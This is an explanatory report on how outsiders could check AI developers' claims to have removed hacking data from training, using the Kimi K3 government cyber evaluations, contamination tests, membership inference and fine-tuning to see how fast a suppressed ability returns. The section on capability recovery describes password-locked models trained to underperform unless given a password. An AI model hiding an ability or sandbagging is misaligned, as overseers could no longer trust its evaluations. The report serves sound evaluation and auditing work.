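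OpenAI wrote that it had filtered GPT-6 Astra's data for "quality and safety" and used specialised models to generate examples where training data was scarce. Either step could have involved security material. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 on ExploitBench in Moonshot's published figures, but OpenAI's summary doesn't help explain why.

Microsoft was much more open. It listed tasks in which the model scans for vulnerabilities, generates proofs of concept and repairs programs, and it described reinforcement learning in working security environments. The disclosure also serves as advertising, because Microsoft offers the model for this kind of work. It did not say how many tasks there were or how the environments score success. Outsiders can learn that the model practised triggering flaws, but not whether it was ever rewarded for taking control of a program.

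The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, keeps a public list of summaries. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* reports 80 summaries and identifies another 46 models that appear to need one. Moonshot is not on any of the group's lists. A summary might still exist, since the group says many are hard to find. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires a list of the most important domains.

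The group also grades the summaries, using 242 checks of how clearly and completely a developer has filled in the template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. Opus 5 received a C for transparency, and the other two models in the table received a C+. But a developer can get a high grade without revealing much, and could get an A without mentioning a security filter. A model from Bria AI scored 87% for transparency although it was trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires few details.

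### Testing Kimi K3 from outside

Tests can measure what a finished model can do, regardless of what its developer has disclosed. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testing bodies, published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and before its weights were public. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, and did not get its own code to run on any of the 41 flaws.

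The institutes also had K3 attack "The Last Ones", a simulated office network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. These averages are only a rough guide because, as TechInformed points out, later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge.

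K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can attack a weakly defended network once it has access, but ten attempts are too few to show how often it would succeed. A 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 0.3% to 45%. The two best models in earlier tests finished in six and seven of ten attempts. If K3 and the better of those two were equally reliable, a gap as large as one versus seven would occur about 2% of the time, so K3 was probably less reliable.

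A model that failed on all 41 ExploitBench flaws might still succeed on some similar ones. If the 41 were a random sample of such flaws, the model's true success rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. That would still be far below the leading American models, which succeeded on 20 of the 41 on average.

The scores compare underlying ability reasonably well, because the institutes turned off the American models' safeguards and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But K3's hosting setup limited the institutes to a small selection of tests, and their estimate of K3's overall cyber capability relies on ExploitBench alone.

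### The distillation explanation

The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did worse on security tests than on general benchmarks. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for help with hacking, so those outputs would contain plenty of programming but very little exploitation. A model trained on them would be weaker at exploitation than at programming.

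This account is plausible, but other explanations fit the scores equally well. K3 may be weak at long, exact reasoning, as suggested earlier, which would also explain its poor results in mathematics. Moonshot may also have run less reinforcement learning on hard tasks, or used fewer security exercises than its American rivals. Any of these could lead to a score of 32% on ExploitBench and no working exploits.

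K3's security gap may not be unusual. The Decoder notes that the British institute had earlier estimated that open models trailed by four to seven months in cyber capability, and that K3's results fit this pattern. In that case, K3's strong results on general benchmarks need explaining. They could also have several causes, including training that targeted those benchmarks.

The distillation explanation makes a prediction that outsiders could test. Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 5 allow people to search source code for flaws but block exploit writing. If Fable has similar safeguards, a model distilled from it should be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. ExploitBench can't test this because it gives the model the patch. Even if K3 showed that pattern, that would not confirm the explanation, because Opus 5 shows it too.

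K3's successor doesn't settle the question either. Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench about three months later, so K3 had lacked something Moonshot could supply fairly quickly. This could have been general practice, security data left after the removal, or better training methods.

A properly completed EU summary would be better evidence than any of these scores, because Moonshot would have to name Fable if it had used Fable's outputs. A false statement could expose the company to a fine, although outsiders would still have trouble proving it false.

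### Comparing old and new vulnerabilities

A model may score well on a security test because it remembers the vulnerabilities from its training data. An auditor can check for this by comparing the model's results on vulnerabilities disclosed before and after its training cutoff, the date when its data ends. A model that relies on memory should do worse on the newer ones.

Newer flaws may also be harder. A reference model whose training ended before either set of flaws appeared can help correct for this, as in this invented example.

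| | Older flaws solved | Newer flaws solved | Drop |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model being tested | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Reference model | 40% | 30% | 10 points |

The reference model can't have read about any of the flaws, so its 10-point drop suggests that the newer set is harder. Subtracting that from the tested model's drop leaves five points that memorisation might explain. But both models lost exactly a quarter of their original score, and by that measure the tested model shows no sign of memorisation. The conclusion depends on whether greater difficulty lowers scores by a fixed amount or in proportion, and we can't tell which from the data.

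Small tests make this harder. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success rate from 50% to 40%, a tester needs about 390 vulnerabilities in each group, and ExploitBench has 41 in total.

The cutoff can also be unclear. Anthropic lists May 2026 as the end of Opus 5's knowledge but reports that it collected some of the model's data as late as July. A tester who treated flaws from June as new might include some the model had seen. Developers also often publish a patch before the vulnerability record appears, so useful information can reach the web before the disclosure date.

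The method has found signs of leakage in ordinary programming. In *LiveCodeBench* (2024), Naman Jain and colleagues found that a DeepSeek coding model did much worse on problems published on the practice site LeetCode since about September 2023 than on older ones. Its scores on problems from other sites were steadier, which suggests that LeetCode material had leaked into the training data. In security, Wang and colleagues found no such drop on CyberGym, as described earlier.

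Leakage can't easily explain K3's low score on ExploitBench. The V8 flaws date from after 2023, so K3's training data may well have included public reports about some of them, and those reports could only have raised its score. But leakage could account for part of the American models' lead if their training data contained more of these reports.

Even a perfect test of this kind would provide little evidence about whether a developer removed security data. A model trained on thousands of exploit tasks would have learned methods that work on new flaws, so its scores might not drop after the cutoff. A strong general model that had never seen such a task could show the same pattern.

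### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference tries to establish whether a model trained on a particular text. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the text. For a text of *T* tokens, the average error is:

loss = −(1/*T*) × Σ log *P*(token *t* given the tokens before it)

Models usually predict text from their training data slightly better than similar text outside it. A tester could therefore calculate a model's loss on an exploit write-up and treat a low value as a sign that the write-up was in the training data. This requires the model's probability for each token, which anyone can calculate for an open-weight model but many commercial services don't provide.

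A low loss can also mean that a text is predictable. Vulnerability records repeat the same phrases thousands of times, so a model can predict a record well without having been trained on it. More advanced methods compare the loss with another model's loss on the same text or use only the least predictable words.

Researchers often score membership inference methods by the probability that they rate a random text from the training data as more likely to be training data than a random text from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Michael Duan and colleagues tested several methods on models with public training data and 160 million to 12 billion parameters. In most settings, the methods barely did better than guessing.

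Duan and colleagues gave two main reasons. Large models see most texts only about once, so any single text leaves little trace. A document outside the training data may also share many passages with one in it, which blurs the boundary between seen and unseen text. This overlap is extreme in security, where dozens of sites copy the same advisory.

Some earlier methods had looked much better because of how researchers tested them. If all the texts from the training data are old and all the texts from outside it are new, a method can succeed by recognising their dates. A CVE number contains a year, so a careless test on vulnerability records would have this flaw.

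Stronger methods do somewhat better but need resources that outsiders rarely have. Jamie Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained many reference models on known samples of the same data to see how the loss on a text changed when a model had trained on it. Their method beat guessing but scored below 0.7 in realistic settings. Outsiders can't train such reference models without knowing roughly what the company's corpus contains.

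Weak evidence about single documents can become useful when a tester combines it across many documents. Suppose a method scores 0.55 on individual write-ups and its results follow a bell curve. With about 500 write-ups that may have been in the training data and 500 comparable ones that certainly were not, a tester would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the groups. *LLM Dataset Inference* (Maini et al., 2024) used this idea to identify which parts of a known corpus a model had trained on.

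The comparison group is hard to obtain because an exploit archive would need unpublished write-ups by the same kinds of authors from the same period. The archive could prepare for future audits by withholding a random sample of write-ups or by planting unique strings in its pages. A model that can complete such a string has almost certainly trained on a copy of the page, but failure to complete it doesn't rule out training on the page.

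These methods can therefore sometimes disprove a developer's claim of removal, but they can't confirm it. They also detect practice tasks poorly, because a tester needs a candidate text and outsiders can't get one from a private reinforcement-learning environment. For K3.1 Pro, even a positive result might not contradict Moonshot's claim, because the text could have come from K3's pretraining.

### Measuring how quickly an ability returns

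A tester with access to a model's weights can also train it on the missing subject and measure how much training it takes to restore the ability. The faster the ability returns, the more likely it is that the developer only suppressed it, rather than that the model never had it. In the biology experiments described earlier, a few hundred training steps could often undo unlearning, but the models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data resisted 10,000 steps.

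There is good evidence that fine-tuning can expose a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew the ability was still there. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore it without the password.

Rapid improvement at hacking is harder to interpret because a model with strong general skills may learn hacking quickly. Zhuo and colleagues needed only a few hundred trajectories to make an ordinary model better at hacking challenges, even though nobody had deliberately hidden that ability. If K3.1 Pro improved just as fast, outsiders could not tell whether it was recovering an old skill or learning a new one.

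A tester could train K3.1 Pro on exploit tasks and, separately, on equally difficult tasks in an obscure programming language, then compare how fast it improved at each. Much faster progress on exploits would suggest that the model already had relevant knowledge. The choice of comparison task would still be disputable, because no other skill has exactly the same relationship to general programming.

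Cost is another obstacle with a model as large as K3.1 Pro. The experiment would also create the stronger hacking model that the removal was supposed to prevent, so it is best suited to an institute that can keep that model secure. For closed models such as Opus 5, outsiders can't run the experiment without the developer's help.

### What would make a removal claim checkable

A developer that claims to have removed security data should first define what it removed by publishing its written rule, with examples of difficult cases such as a patch or a task that requires the model to reproduce a crash. It should also report how many documents, tokens and tasks it removed at each stage and what replaced them. For a model like K3.1 Pro, it would have to state separately what data the original model had already been trained on.

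The developer would then need to compare versions trained with and without the material, using the same amount of training for both. It should report the number of test tasks, the result of every attempt, and the software and time limits. Without the number of tasks, which Moonshot left out, readers can't judge whether a difference between two scores is meaningful.

Developers should report results on coding and patching alongside those on exploitation. Otherwise, a developer could make a model worse at everything and call this a successful removal. Two training runs on identical data produce slightly different models, so comparing a single pair of models can mislead. Repeating a large run is expensive, but a developer could repeat the comparison on smaller models that can already do some of the tasks.

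The developer can't safely publish the more dangerous version of an open-weight model, so it could let UK AISI and CAISI, or another trusted tester, run both versions under supervision on tests that the developer has not seen. The tester could also retrain the released version and report how much data it took to match the other one. This would show how long the removal might hold up after release, which comparing the original scores can't.

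Outsiders would still have to trust that the developer described its data honestly. An auditor could privately check the developer's data records and a sample of the material it removed. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the records when it releases the model. Altered records would produce a different hash, so an auditor who saw the records later could confirm that they had not changed since the release. The hash would not prove that the original records were complete.

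Much of this requires no new law. The EU template already has optional comment fields, where Anthropic could define the cyber tasks it left out of Opus 5 and state how many there were.
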